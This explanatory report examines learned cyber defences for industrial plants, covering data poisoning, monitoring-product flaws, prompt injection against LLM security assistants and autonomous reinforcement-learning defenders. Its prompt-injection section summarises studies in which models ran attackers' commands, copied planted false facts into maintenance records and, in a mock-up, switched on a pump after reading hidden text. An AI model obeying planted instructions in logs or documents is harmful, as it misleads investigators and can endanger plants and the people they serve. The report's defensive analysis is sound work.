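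Review before retraining requires a person to approve each new version. At the tank, a reviewer would ask why *d* had risen and could send someone to compare the water level with the reading. A neural network is harder to review because even a small autoencoder for four signals, such as one studied by Kravchik and colleagues, has about 68,000 parameters. The reviewer can judge it only by how it behaves in tests, and a small waterworks may have nobody qualified to do this.

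Certified defences give the strongest guarantees, because they come with a proof that a limited amount of poisoned data cannot change a given decision. One approach, which *Run-Off Election* (2023) builds on, combines many classifiers. In a simple version, 50 classifiers each learn from a separate part of the data and then vote. If 40 vote "attack" and 10 vote "normal", an attacker has to change at least 15 votes to prevent a majority for "attack". Each altered record can affect only one classifier, so 14 altered records cannot change the decision.

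Researchers have mostly developed these methods for images, where 14 altered examples may be a meaningful number, but in a plant that records data every second, 14 records cover only 14 seconds. Dividing the data by day would make the guarantee more useful, since an attacker would have to tamper with readings on at least 15 days. But each model would then have less varied data to learn from and would probably raise more false alarms. The guarantee also covers only the training data, so an attacker could still use evasion. Voting also wouldn't help if a design mistake caused all 50 models to miss an attack.

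## What other ways in does the learning pipeline open?

Evasion and poisoning depend on how a model decides or learns, but an attacker can also target the systems that support it. A learned defence needs devices to collect data, storage, a connection to wherever training takes place, and software to run the model, and an intruder can misuse any of them. Ordinary monitoring software has most of the same weaknesses, but learning makes some of them worse because it needs more data and more frequent updates. Assistants based on language models also add a new weakness.

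### Links out of the plant

A detector for the tank could run on a small computer next to the historian. Suppliers also sell detectors that run in the cloud, and CISA notes that some OT devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to work. Either arrangement can give outsiders a new path into the plant.

Intruders have used such paths in OT, though not ones that a plant had opened for a machine-learning defence. Dragos (2026) reports that Voltzite, the group that studied what makes processes shut down, took over cellular gateways at American pipeline operators and moved from there to engineers' workstations. The cellular modems at many of the water systems hit in July 2026 left a similar opening.

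CISA recommends that the plant push its data out to the AI system, which then needs no standing access to the OT network. A data diode can enforce this in hardware. A detector in the cloud can still warn the tank's operator by text message, which requires no connection into the plant. But a detector inside the plant needs occasional model updates, which can't come in through the diode. Someone has to carry each update in or open a second connection for it.

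Training and running the detector on site avoids the problem, if the plant has staff who can maintain it. A small waterworks probably lacks such staff, and would have to choose between a supplier's remote connection and no detector.

### What the collected data reveal

According to CISA, gathering operational data in one place creates a risk, because attackers can use it to plan more precise physical damage. A day of the tank's historian records would show an intruder when the pump starts and stops and how fast the water rises. The records would not reveal the float switch, which never operates on a normal day, but a maintenance file might.

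Groups already steal this kind of information from OT networks. Dragos says that one group, Azurite, took network diagrams, alarm data and process information from engineering workstations in several industries. A Dragos briefing (2026) says that another, Voltzite, took sensor and process data. Neither group needed a learned defence to be in place, and there seems to be no public case of a detector's training data being stolen from a plant. But those data would save an intruder a lot of work, since they cover months of operation and engineers have already cleaned and labelled them.

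The trained model can also reveal the process, a risk specific to machine learning. CISA warns that a model may preserve, in statistical form, measurements that the plant would otherwise have discarded. The tank's model has only two parameters, but a thief could learn from them that the level rises or falls by 0.05 m every ten seconds. A thief who also had the allowance and the threshold could work out the stealthy attack described earlier without observing the plant. A stolen model of a larger plant would turn a black-box attacker into a white-box one.

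Plants can limit the loss by collecting only the signals the detector uses, encrypting them and logging who reads them. A contract can specify where the supplier stores the data and whether it may use the data to train other models. Deleting old data would help further, but engineers may need it to retrain a poisoned detector, so an offline archive is a reasonable compromise.

### Flaws in monitoring products

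A passive monitoring device receives a copy of the network traffic and sends nothing to the controllers. An active one also logs in to devices to check details such as their software version, so it holds passwords for much of the plant.

Nozomi Networks' *Disabled and non-configurable certificate/host key validation in Smart Polling* (2026) discloses a flaw in one such product. The product's polling feature encrypted its connections but never checked the identity of the device at the other end. An attacker between the product and the device could pose as the device, capture the password and use it to tamper with the real device, or with any other device that had the same password. The company's staff found the flaw, and an update released by September 2026 fixes it.

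Two months earlier, Nozomi Networks' *DoS through oversized audit log entries in Guardian/CMC before 26.2.0* (2026) had disclosed that someone without a login could overload the same product. An intruder could do this to blind the defence just before an attack. Such flaws also affect other suppliers' equipment. Siemens had to release a new version of a network device because of earlier flaws in Nozomi's software, according to CISA's *Siemens RUGGEDCOM APE1808 Devices* (2026).

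A flaw in Radiflow's collector of industrial network traffic received the maximum severity score of 10. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-3499* (2025), anyone who could reach the collector's management network could run commands on it with administrator rights, without logging in.

These products are made for OT, but there seems to be no public report of an attacker using any of these flaws in a plant. The disclosures also do not show that monitoring products are unusually insecure, since a company that looks hard for its own mistakes and publishes them will have a longer list than one that does neither. None of the flaws involved machine learning, so a conventional monitoring product could have had all of them.

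Active monitoring can also cause problems when it works as intended. In its contract terms, Dragos (2026) warns that its optional querying software could leave operators unable to monitor or control devices, and recommends using it during maintenance where possible. The robot arm that swung round during a routine network scan is an example of this kind of risk.

Passive monitoring avoids this danger and needs no passwords for the controllers. If a plant needs active queries, it can give the monitoring product a separate account on each device that can read settings but not change them. This follows the principle of least privilege, that a program or person should have only the access their task requires. Such an account would have reduced the harm from the polling flaw, because an attacker who stole its password could not have used it to start a pump. But many old controllers don't support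 separate accounts.

### Model files and libraries

A model file should contain little more than numbers, but pickle, a common file format for models written in the Python language, can also contain instructions that the computer runs when it loads the file. In early 2024 the security firm JFrog reported finding about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. At least one opened a connection through which an outsider could control the computer. Researchers testing the site probably made some of the models.

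The libraries used to train and run models carry a similar risk. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. For five days, people who installed PyTorch's preview version on Linux could receive the malicious package, which stole files and access keys. Neither case is known to have involved an industrial plant, but an engineer who builds a detector from public models and libraries depends on the same sources.

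Engineers can avoid the first problem with a format such as safetensors, which stores only numbers and basic labels. They can reduce the second by installing a fixed, checked version of each library on a computer with no internet connection. Neither measure removes a backdoor that an attacker has trained into the numbers.

### Trusted updates

Suppliers can sign models and updates so that the plant's computers reject anything altered on the way. Signing does not help if the attacker is inside the supplier's own systems, as happened at SolarWinds, an American software company. Its Orion product monitors networks, so it has wide access to them. Intruders whom the US government links to Russia's foreign intelligence service added malware to Orion's updates from March to June 2020, as CPO Magazine reports, and SolarWinds then signed the updates as usual.

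CyberScoop's *Hundreds of electric utilities downloaded SolarWinds backdoor, regulator says* reports that about a quarter of some 1,500 electric utilities had installed the malware, and a minority of those had it in their OT networks. The utilities reported no significant further activity by the intruders. Cybersecurity Dive reported at the time that security experts thought it might be too early to know the full impact, but no resulting power cut has come to light since. The intruders seem to have mainly wanted to spy on government agencies.

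An update can also do damage without an attacker. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out new detection rules for its Falcon software, which protects individual computers. The software supplied 20 values for the rules to examine, but one of the new rules required a 21st. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, and staff had to repair many by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Most of the damage was in IT, though Tesla reportedly stopped some production lines.

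Falcon uses machine learning, but the file that caused the crash contained rules, so any defence that updates itself carries this risk. Going without such software is also risky. Security software on individual computers blocked the data-wiping program at the Polish heating plant in December 2025.

The usual remedy is to try each update on a spare computer, then on a few that are in use, and to keep the previous version ready. Dragos installs updates automatically for customers who use its hosted software and leaves installation to those who run it themselves. Leaving installation to the customer suits a plant that tests its updates, but a plant that never installs them will keep the old flaws.

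Testing an update to a learned model has to include replaying recorded attacks, because a bad model may run without errors and still miss them. Where the software runs also matters. If the tank's detector crashed, the operator would lose only its alarms if it had its own computer, but could also lose the display of the tank if it shared a computer with the operator's screen.

### Assistants that read an attacker's words

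Security teams increasingly use large language models to summarise logs, explain alarms and draft reports. Such a model receives its instructions and the material it processes as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this by putting instructions in the material. Logs are an easy place to put them because outsiders write part of the text. For example, a failed login to a plant's gateway usually leaves the typed user name in the log, and that name could be an instruction to the model.

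LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* showed this with three models in 2025. A consultant at the security firm planted text in a web request and in failed logins, and each model then gave the wrong source for the activity. One summary blamed a computer in the payroll department, which could have sent investigators to the wrong machine. These were single examples from IT, and the consultant did not report how often the method fails.

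In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) measured this for eight models that read cloud logs and could run commands to fix faults. Each model faced 32 planted instructions five times. The share of trials in which a model ran the attacker's exact command ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 86.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. Telling the models not to carry out fixes cut the share to 0% for most of them, but Llama still ran the command in 30% of trials. This test also covered only IT systems.

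*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) is the published test that comes closest to a plant's real paperwork, though it used synthetic documents. It tested five models on writing six kinds of industrial document, including maintenance work orders based on sensor logs and technicians' notes. Planted instructions succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials. They succeeded 57.0% of the time when hidden in the source documents, which is the more realistic case for an outsider, and 73.2% of the time when placed at the end of the user's request.

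The results depended on the model and the attacker's aim. Attacks succeeded in 10.7% of trials on a Claude Sonnet model and in 84% to 90% on three small open-weight models. Crude orders to ignore earlier instructions never worked on Claude, but requests to replace a true fact with a false one worked 45% of the time. Across all the models, such falsifications succeeded in 97% of trials involving maintenance work orders. Watson and colleagues suggest that these requests resemble ordinary corrections, which a model should accept.

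At the waterworks, an attacker might add a line to a technician's notes saying that someone tested the float switch last week. If the assistant copied this into the maintenance record, a stuck switch could go unnoticed for months. A human clerk might copy the line too, so part of this risk is ordinary forgery. Language models add to the risk because they may follow instructions that a person would find suspicious or never see.

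*From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, by the pseudonymous researcher veganmosfet (2025), reports the one test that involved plant controls. The researcher connected an AI assistant to a mock-up of a plant's control software through a freely available connector that could both read and change values. Asked to summarise a document containing hidden text, the assistant switched on a pump. The engineer would normally have had to approve this, but in the scenario had grown tired of such requests and set them all to be accepted automatically. No real machine was involved, and a newer model might have ignored the text, but the connector had no bug and did what its permissions allowed.

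Attackers have begun to try prompt injection outside the laboratory. In 2025, the security firm Check Point found a malware sample containing instructions for any AI analysing it to report that it was harmless. Slides from the 2026 Black Hat Asia conference reproduce the instructions, which failed against the models Check Point tried. There seems to be no public case of prompt injection against an assistant in a working plant.

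### What one OT assistant may do

In June 2026, Dragos launched EmberAI, an assistant built into its OT monitoring product. Analysts can ask it in plain English about the plant's devices, alarms and known vulnerabilities. It suggests which of these to deal with first, proposes next steps and drafts incident reports. None of the functions Dragos lists sends commands to a controller, and the analyst makes the final decision. Administrators choose who may use it. A separate Dragos connector lets customers query the same monitoring data with their own AI models, using an account with read permission.

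It is less clear where the data go. Dragos said at the launch that customer data never leave the customer's environment, and it promises on its product page not to share them with third parties. Under the contract terms, dated May 2026, third-party AI technologies may process what customers submit. These statements may be compatible, for instance if the outside company's model runs on the customer's computers, but a plant's operator should get a written explanation before connecting the assistant to sensitive data.

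A plant that keeps the assistant on site may have to use a model small enough for its own hardware, and the small models that Watson and colleagues tested were the easiest to deceive. Those models were old by 2026, and newer ones may be harder to deceive, but the plant would have to test this.

Read-only access is the most useful protection, because an assistant that cannot write to the control system cannot start a pump, whatever it reads. Asking a person to confirm each action is weaker, as the mock-up showed, because people stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless. CISA also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

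A read-only assistant can still leave an attack out of its summary. Plants can guard against that by having conventional software raise the alarms, letting the assistant explain alarms but not close them, and showing the original log entries beside every summary. Even a model that spots the trick can make mistakes. In one trial by Watson and colleagues, Claude warned that a document contained a suspicious confidential reference number, but printed the number in the warning.

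## What goes wrong when a learned defence can act on its own?

An autonomous response changes the network or the process without waiting for a person. The main argument for it is speed. If the float switch has stuck, the tank overflows a minute after the frozen sensor sets off the alarm, and an attack on a generator can do its damage in a fraction of a second. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), a report on a NATO workshop, argued that defenders would need software that reacts far faster than people, before malware can do major damage or disable the defence. Delay is especially dangerous on a power grid, where failures can spread from one part to the next while operators are still calculating a response, as Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks*.

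The other argument for letting a defence act on its own is that nobody may be on duty to respond to an alarm. A ship at sea may have no security specialist aboard, which is one reason Wilson, Menzies and colleagues (2024) favour autonomous defences in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security*.

### From an alert to a shutdown

A defence can have more or less power to act, and a mistake generally costs more as that power grows.

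| Response | At the tank | Cost if there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Sends the operator a message | A wasted trip, and less trust in the next alarm |
| Advice | Recommends stopping the pump | The same, or worse if the operator follows the advice |
| Blocking traffic | Rejects commands from one computer | An engineer cannot change a setting |
| Isolating the controller | Cuts the PLC off from the network | The operator's screen stops updating |
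| Stopping the process | Cuts the power to the pump | The town may lose its water |

An isolated PLC keeps running its program, so a mistaken isolation may do no harm for days. But the operators can no longer monitor or control the equipment. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* describes the same loss in an attack on Polish wind and solar farms. Isolation can also come too late. If an intruder has already altered the program, the PLC keeps running the altered version, and the operators can no longer correct it remotely.

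Stopping a process can be dangerous, even when it looks like the cautious choice. Suppose the defence cuts the pump when the frozen sensor sets off the alarm. The tank then holds 0.8 m of water, and the level falls by 0.005 m per second, so it runs dry after 0.8 / 0.005 = 160 seconds. This prevents an overflow but cuts off the town's water. In a chemical plant, a reactor may still need cooling after its feed stops, so a defence that cut all power could cause a runaway reaction.

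False alarms can also come when equipment is needed most. If the tank's detector had been able to act on its own, it would have responded to the town's extra water use by stopping the pump.

### Provoking a shutdown

An intruder who can trigger false alarms can make an automatic defence cause an outage. The attackers who used the Triton malware accidentally caused a Saudi plant's safety system to shut it down. An attacker could use an automatic defence to do something similar on purpose.

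To flood the floor at the tank, an attacker must report a false level for 100 seconds, and the float switch must be stuck. If the defence cuts the pump whenever the cumulative sum, S, exceeds 0.10 m, an attacker can empty the tank with one false reading, even when every protection works. The attacker reports a level that is 0.08 m too high. The residual is 0.08 m for that reading and −0.08 m for the next reading, which is accurate, so S rises from zero to 0.06 m and then to 0.12 m. The pump stops, and the tank is dry within three minutes unless someone restarts the pump.

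Provoking a shutdown requires much less skill than hiding from a detector. The false alarms that Jia and colleagues provoked on SWaT would have wasted an operator's time, but an automatic defence might have stopped the plant at the first one. Repeated shutdowns could also persuade the operators to switch the defence off, leaving the plant open to another attack. There seems to be no public record of an attacker causing a learned defence to shut down a plant, but few plants are likely to have given one that power.

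### When does automatic shutdown pay?

Whether automatic shutdown is worth having depends on how often it acts by mistake. Take a small waterworks, with these invented figures:

- An attack comes once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year.
- Without automatic shutdown, an attack costs $400,000 on average, allowing for those that staff or the float switch stop.
- The defence catches 90% of attacks in time to prevent the damage.
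- Every shutdown costs $10,000, whether or not there was an attack.

Without automatic shutdown, the expected loss is 0.05 × 400,000 = $20,000 a year. With it, the waterworks still pays for missed attacks, justified shutdowns and *f* false shutdowns a year:

0.05 × 0.1 × 400,000 + 0.05 × 0.9 × 10,000 + 10,000*f* = 2,450 + 10,000*f*

| False shutdowns a year | Expected loss a year | Compared with no automatic shutdown |
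|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,450 | Saves $17,550 |
| 1 | $12,450 | Saves $7,550 |
| 2 | $22,450 | Costs $2,450 more |
| 12 | $122,450 | Costs $102,450 more |
| 105 | $1,052,450 | Costs $1,032,450 more |

The result changes sign at about 1.8 false shutdowns a year. A detector that makes a decision every ten seconds reaches that rate with one false shutdown in about 1.8 million decisions. The last row uses the 105 false incidents a year from the earlier example, in which false alarms came in long runs.

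More generally, the break-even number of false shutdowns is

attacks per year × share caught × (damage / cost of a shutdown − 1)

If the damage costs 40 times as much as a shutdown, the plant can tolerate 0.05 × 0.9 × 39 ≈ 1.8 false shutdowns a year. If it costs 1,000 times as much, the plant can tolerate about 45. This helps explain why generators have long had automatic protection, since disconnecting one needlessly costs much less than replacing it.

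Provoked shutdowns count towards *f* too. A defence with one accidental shutdown a year saves the waterworks $7,550, but adding one provoked shutdown a year would turn that saving into a loss. A silent trial of the detector would estimate the number of accidental shutdowns but would be little help in predicting the number of provoked ones, because an attacker decides how many there are.

Sohag, Dina and Wollega (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning for Cyber-Physical Risk-Aware Power Grid Operations*, also set separate penalties for missed attacks and false alarms. They added these penalties to the running costs of the generators concerned, so that a program planning the grid's output would rely less on generators where the detector made costly mistakes. Repeatedly retraining the detector and replanning reduced costs by at most 0.2% on one dataset and 0.07% on the other. They chose the penalties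 that gave the lowest planned cost instead of estimating them from real damage, so the results don't show how much a missed attack would cost.

### Training a defender by trial and error

Researchers usually train autonomous defenders by reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns from the results of its own actions. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, draw on a workshop of 25 specialists to describe the usual setup. A simulated attacker tries to spread through a simulated network while the agent defends it. At each step, the agent receives some information about the state of the network, such as which machines have raised alerts. It then chooses an action, such as restoring a machine to a clean copy of its software, and receives a number called the reward. Over many thousands of simulated attacks, the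 agent becomes more likely to choose the actions that led to higher total rewards.

The total gives less weight to later rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here *r₁* is the reward after the first step, and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Hicks and colleagues give as typical rewards −2 when a machine is compromised, −1 for restoring a machine and +0.1 for not intervening. Suppose γ is 0.9, the simulation lasts three steps, a compromised machine costs −2 at every step until the agent restores it, and restoring works at once. One machine has raised an alert:

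- Restore it, then do nothing: −1 + 0.09 + 0.081 ≈ −0.83.
- Do nothing, and the machine was clean: 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 ≈ 0.27.
- Do nothing, and it was compromised: −1.9 − 1.71 − 1.539 ≈ −5.15.

Restoring the machine is the better choice if the chance that it is compromised is above about 20%. If the penalty for restoring were −2 instead of −1, that threshold would rise to about 39%. Whoever sets the rewards therefore decides, perhaps without realising it, how readily the defence will disrupt the plant.

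*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) tests how much the choice of reward matters. The researchers used two simulators, one with simple networks of 2 to 50 machines and one with a more realistic network of 13, and trained each type of agent 25 times. The table shows the average number of compromised machines for four of their rewards, and the average in the worst 5% of tests on the realistic network.

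| Reward | Simple networks | Realistic network | Realistic network, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus when no machine is compromised | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| The same bonus, plus a penalty for the worst outcome | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Penalty for the worst outcome only | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Detailed penalties for states and actions | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

Bates and colleagues recommend simple rewards tied to the goal. Agents trained with a simple bonus restored machines less often than those trained with detailed penalties, even though they weren't penalised for restoring. Penalising only the worst outcome works badly because, as a defender improves, it rarely encounters that outcome and has little left to learn from.

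The case for simple rewards is weaker on the realistic network. The averages are close, and the detailed penalties gave the best result in the worst 5% of tests. Agents trained with the simple bonus let the attacker disrupt the operational server, its main target, 0.28 times per simulated attack, compared with 0.03 for agents trained with the detailed penalties. Bates and colleagues call the higher rate slightly elevated. In a plant, the equivalent of that server might be the computer that runs the process, and many operators would accept a few more infected office machines to protect it.

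### A ship's control system

Wilson and colleagues built a simulator of the system that runs a ship's propulsion and chilled water. An agent can contain an infected device, clean it, return it to service or wait. Containing a device stops the infection from spreading but puts it out of action. When two agents worked together with a quarter of alerts missing, the average outcome was 0.98, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half.

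That experiment had no false alerts. Wilson, Holmes and colleagues (2024) tested a single agent with them in *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency*. In their hardest setting, each device had a 3% chance of a false alert at every step, some alerts came late, and a quarter of the agent's actions failed. The agent's average reward fell from 0.977 in the easiest setting to −2.791 in the hardest. A short list of hand-written rules scored −1.895 in the hardest setting and also beat the agent in the two easier ones.

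Training the agent on easy simulations first and then on harder ones raised its score in the hardest setting to −0.569. Removing invalid actions from its choices as well raised the score to 0.137. That is well above the score of the hand-written rules, but far below the agent's score with perfect alerts. Other conditions also got harder between those two settings, so false alerts cannot account for the whole difference.

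### Unfamiliar networks and real machines

A defender trained on one network may fail on another. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Wolk and colleagues in which listing the machines in a different order could make a defender perform much worse. Many defenders have one input for each machine, so they also have to be retrained when a machine is added.

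Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, avoid this by condensing a network of any size into 70 numbers. Their agent chooses from five general actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host", and a separate program works out which machine that is. One trained agent could defend several parts of a simulated network, with 16 to 48 machines each, without retraining. All the parts were in the same simulator and faced the same kind of attacker, so this is good evidence that the agent can handle changes in network size, but not that it would work in a different kind of plant.

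Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, moved agents from a simulator to 37 virtual machines running real software. For two hours, an automated attacker tried to take over the machines while simulated staff sent emails and opened files. The defender could turn a machine off or block its traffic to other parts of the network. Penalties were larger for more important machines, and blocking a machine carried half the penalty of turning it off. The table shows the average total penalty from attack and defence when simulated staff were present (lower is better).

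| Defender | Direct attacker | Exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Acts on every alert | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Trained agent | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Agent trained with false and missing alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

The direct attacker took the quickest route to the payroll server and compromised few other machines. Doing nothing worked better against it than any automated defence, because the defenders responded to false alerts by shutting down or disconnecting machines that staff were using. Against the exploring attacker, only the agent trained with imperfect alerts did better than doing nothing. Removing up to three machines from the network did not significantly change any defender's results.

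Nyberg and colleagues estimate that damage from the direct attacker would have to count for roughly 30% more before any automated defender was worth using. This estimate fits the runs without simulated staff. In the runs with staff, the averages imply that this damage would have to count for about 3.4 times as much.

People did best overall, but only five took part, and they had two hours. Someone with only a minute to save a tank might do much worse. It was also an office network, where turning off a machine cannot empty a tank.

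### An attacker that practises

Most of these agents trained against attackers that follow a fixed script. In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small language model to plan attacks on particular defenders in simulators, using the results to improve its plans. In one simulator, four published defenders scored an average of 628% worse against this model than against the standard attacker. In another, the defender lost more than 99% of its reward.

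These percentages show that a good score against a scripted attacker is a poor guide to performance against a determined one. They don't measure damage, because the scores are arbitrary. The attacker could practise without limit on a defender that never changed. An intruder in a working plant could not do that unnoticed, but might be able to practise on a bought copy of the same product.

Defenders can also practise against simulated attackers. Potteiger and colleagues gave one such attacker two new abilities, including a break-in method with a 10% chance of detection instead of 95%. They trained it to use them, then retrained the defenders against it. The retrained defenders did much better against the new attacks and still coped with the old ones. Like adversarial training of detectors, this prepares a defender only for attacks that someone has thought to simulate.

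### What the simulators leave out

Hicks and colleagues list many ways in which simulators differ from real networks. In simulators, attackers and defenders often take turns, whereas real ones can act at any time. In experiments by Bates and colleagues on simple networks, defenders trained with the best reward allowed an average of 0.90 compromised machines when the attacker always moved first, and 4.50 when the order varied. Some simulators also give the agent information no real defender would have, such as whether a machine is truly compromised. Others have no ordinary users, so an agent can learn to stop attacks in ways that would also stop everyone from working.

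The network simulators described here leave out the physical process, which is the most serious omission for a plant. They mostly count infected machines and interrupted services, and none would show that the tank runs dry 160 seconds after the pump stops. Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues do model the flow of power through a grid and train their agent to keep it within limits. But their agent responds to attacks that a detector has already observed, so their work does not address false alarms.

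*Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, Rivest and colleagues, 2025) states that agents trained in such simulators are not used in operational settings. According to Hicks and colleagues, a British defence programme has moved an agent from a simulator to a real test system with some success, but this took a lot of engineering work.

### Smaller, reversible actions

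Supporters of autonomous response can reply that a defence doesn't need the power to stop a plant. Suppose the waterworks' defence may only block commands to the PLC from computers other than the operator's screen, and each block ends after ten minutes. If a mistaken block costs $100 and the defence stops half as many attacks as before, it breaks even at 0.05 × 0.45 × (4,000 − 1) ≈ 90 false blocks a year, 50 times the previous limit of 1.8 false shutdowns. However, the most the waterworks could save falls from $17,550 to about $9,000 a year.

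Tholl and colleagues changed a simulator so that their agent could disconnect a machine and later reconnect it, with a larger penalty for more important machines. Disconnecting a machine did not remove the intruder, who could carry on as soon as the agent reconnected it, so the action only gave someone time to clean the machine.

Engineers can enforce such limits outside the learned model. The method that Wilson and colleagues used to remove invalid actions could also remove dangerous ones, whatever the agent has learned. Kott and colleagues suggested physically separating lethal functions from the part of a weapon system that an agent controls. A plant could similarly disconnect its agent from the circuit that powers the pump and leave shutdowns to people and the safety system.

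Blocking commands would not stop the frozen-sensor attack, because it doesn't send any. An intruder could also provoke a block to keep an engineer out at a critical moment. A block is easy to lift, but its effects may be hard to undo. If it delays a command to open a cooling valve by ten minutes, the reactor may overheat before the valve opens.

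## How can a plant stay safe when its learned defence fails?

Engineers already design plants assuming that controllers, sensors and operators will sometimes fail. They should assume the same of a learned defence. The plant should stay safe even if the defence misses an attack, raises the alarm too late or comes under an attacker's control.

### Equipment that shares nothing with the detector

Adding a detector to a safety system makes a plant much safer only if the two fail for different reasons. The same is true of a controller and a safety system. If the detector's alarms let staff at the waterworks stop nine attacks in ten, and the float switch independently sticks one time in a hundred, one attack in a thousand floods the floor.

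Layers can share a weakness in less obvious ways. A second controller that reads the same level sensor will accept the same frozen reading. Two devices from one supplier may have the same flaw and receive the same faulty update. The safety controllers that Triton attacked had a physical key that could block program changes, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. A fully independent layer has its own sensor, logic and wiring to the actuator, with no network connection to the rest of the plant.

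IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, grades safety functions by how often they fail when needed. At the lowest grade, a function must work at least nine times in ten. The neural network that detected 31 of SWaT's 36 attacks missed 14%, so it would not meet that requirement even if an operator always responded in time. The comparison is loose because the standard's figures mainly describe equipment that fails by chance, but it is a good reason not to count a learned detector as a safety layer.

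Mechanical devices such as relief valves and float switches are the easiest to keep independent, since no message can change how they behave. But they also stick, corrode and clog, and often nobody notices until the day they are needed. If a switch sticks at an average rate of λ times a year and staff test it every T years, repairing it if necessary, the chance of finding it stuck at a random moment is roughly

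λT / 2

A float switch that sticks once in 50 years on average (λ = 0.02) is stuck 1% of the time if it is tested yearly, about 0.08% if tested monthly, and about 9% if tested every ten years. Lifting the float by hand once a month instead of once a year would therefore make a flood 12 times less likely. The detector would have to help staff stop more than 99% of attacks, instead of 90%, to reduce the risk as much.

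### Starting from the worst outcome

Idaho National Laboratory, which ran the Aurora test, has developed a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. A team lists the physical events that would harm the organisation most, works out what equipment and information each depends on, and plans an attack as an intruder would. It then changes the plant so that the attack can no longer cause the event. The method does not require the team to estimate how likely an attack is, which nobody can do well.

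For the tank, the two worst outcomes are a flooded floor and a town without water. An overflow pipe at 1.05 m that can carry the pump's full output of 20 litres a second would lead the water to a drain even if the float switch stuck. To keep the town supplied, engineers could add a second float switch that starts the pump at 0.3 m and keeps it running until the water reaches 0.5 m, whatever the controller commands. If an attacker froze the reading at 0.6 m with the pump off, the water would fall to 0.3 m after 60 seconds and trigger this switch. The level would then move between 0.3 m and 0.5 m until the attack ended.

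The second switch would also restart a pump that a learned defence had stopped by mistake, provided the defence acted through the PLC and could not cut the pump's power. A bigger tank would help too. If its base were 20 square metres instead of two, the tank would take 20 minutes to empty while the reading was frozen, rather than two minutes, which might give someone time to drive over.

The same approach works for chemical dosing. At Oldsmar, a dosing pump too small to deliver more than twice the usual dose would have limited the lye to 200 parts per million, regardless of what the screen showed.

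Some hazards have no cheap physical limit. For example, the usual protection against an attack like the Aurora test is a relay, which is itself a small computer. A team can also remove only the outcomes it thinks of, and the tank's designers considered overflow but not drought. There seems to be no published comparison of plants with and without the method. The physics of an individual change, such as the overflow pipe, is hard to dispute, but the team has to judge whether it has found all the important changes.

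### Rules as a second check

Simple rules can catch some of what a learned detector misses. A physics rule connects the readings to the process. For example, the level must rise if the pump is on. Another kind of rule comes from the controller's logic and connects its commands to the readings, such as requiring the pump to be off if the reported level is 0.8 m or more. The table shows how each rule would perform against four attacks on the tank, with the cumulative sum from earlier as the physics rule.

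| Attack | Physics rule | Logic rule | Float switch at 1.0 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading frozen at 0.6 m, pump on | Alarm after 40 s | No alarm | Stops the pump |
| Program altered to ignore the 0.8 m limit | No alarm | Alarm once the level passes 0.8 m | Stops the pump |
| Reading falsified a little at a time | No alarm | No alarm | Stops the pump |
| Reading frozen at 0.6 m, pump off | Alarm after 40 s | No alarm | No effect |

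The logic rule misses the frozen sensor because the controller responds correctly to a false reading. The physics rule misses the altered program because the water really rises as the pump runs.

Writing such rules by hand takes a long time in a large plant. Zhou and colleagues used a program to find them in SWaT's normal data, and in about four hours it found 15 that held throughout. On the attack data, the rules reached an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.76 for the best of nine neural detectors, although the researchers chose every threshold with hindsight. Windowed PCA scored slightly higher, at 0.88, in the earlier table. The main advantage of the rules is that an operator can see which one the plant has broken.

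They do raise some false alarms. Zhou and colleagues report them on 0.68% of normal records, which is almost 600 a day at one record a second, though the precision in their results implies a lower rate of about 160 a day. Some came just after an attack, while the water was still returning to its usual level, and an operator might well want those alarms.

A more serious limitation is that the method relies on genuine readings. Eleven of the 36 attacks falsified readings that none of the recovered logic covered, so the researchers used permitted ranges instead, such as 780 to 1,020 mm for one tank. A false level of 900 mm would pass that check. The rules also need to run somewhere the intruder has not reached. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding them to existing products that monitor the signals of sensors and actuators directly.

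### Running the plant by hand

Manual operation has the best record in real attacks, including those on Ukraine's grid in 2015 and Braham's waterworks in July 2026. It is much less clear how long most plants could keep running manually.

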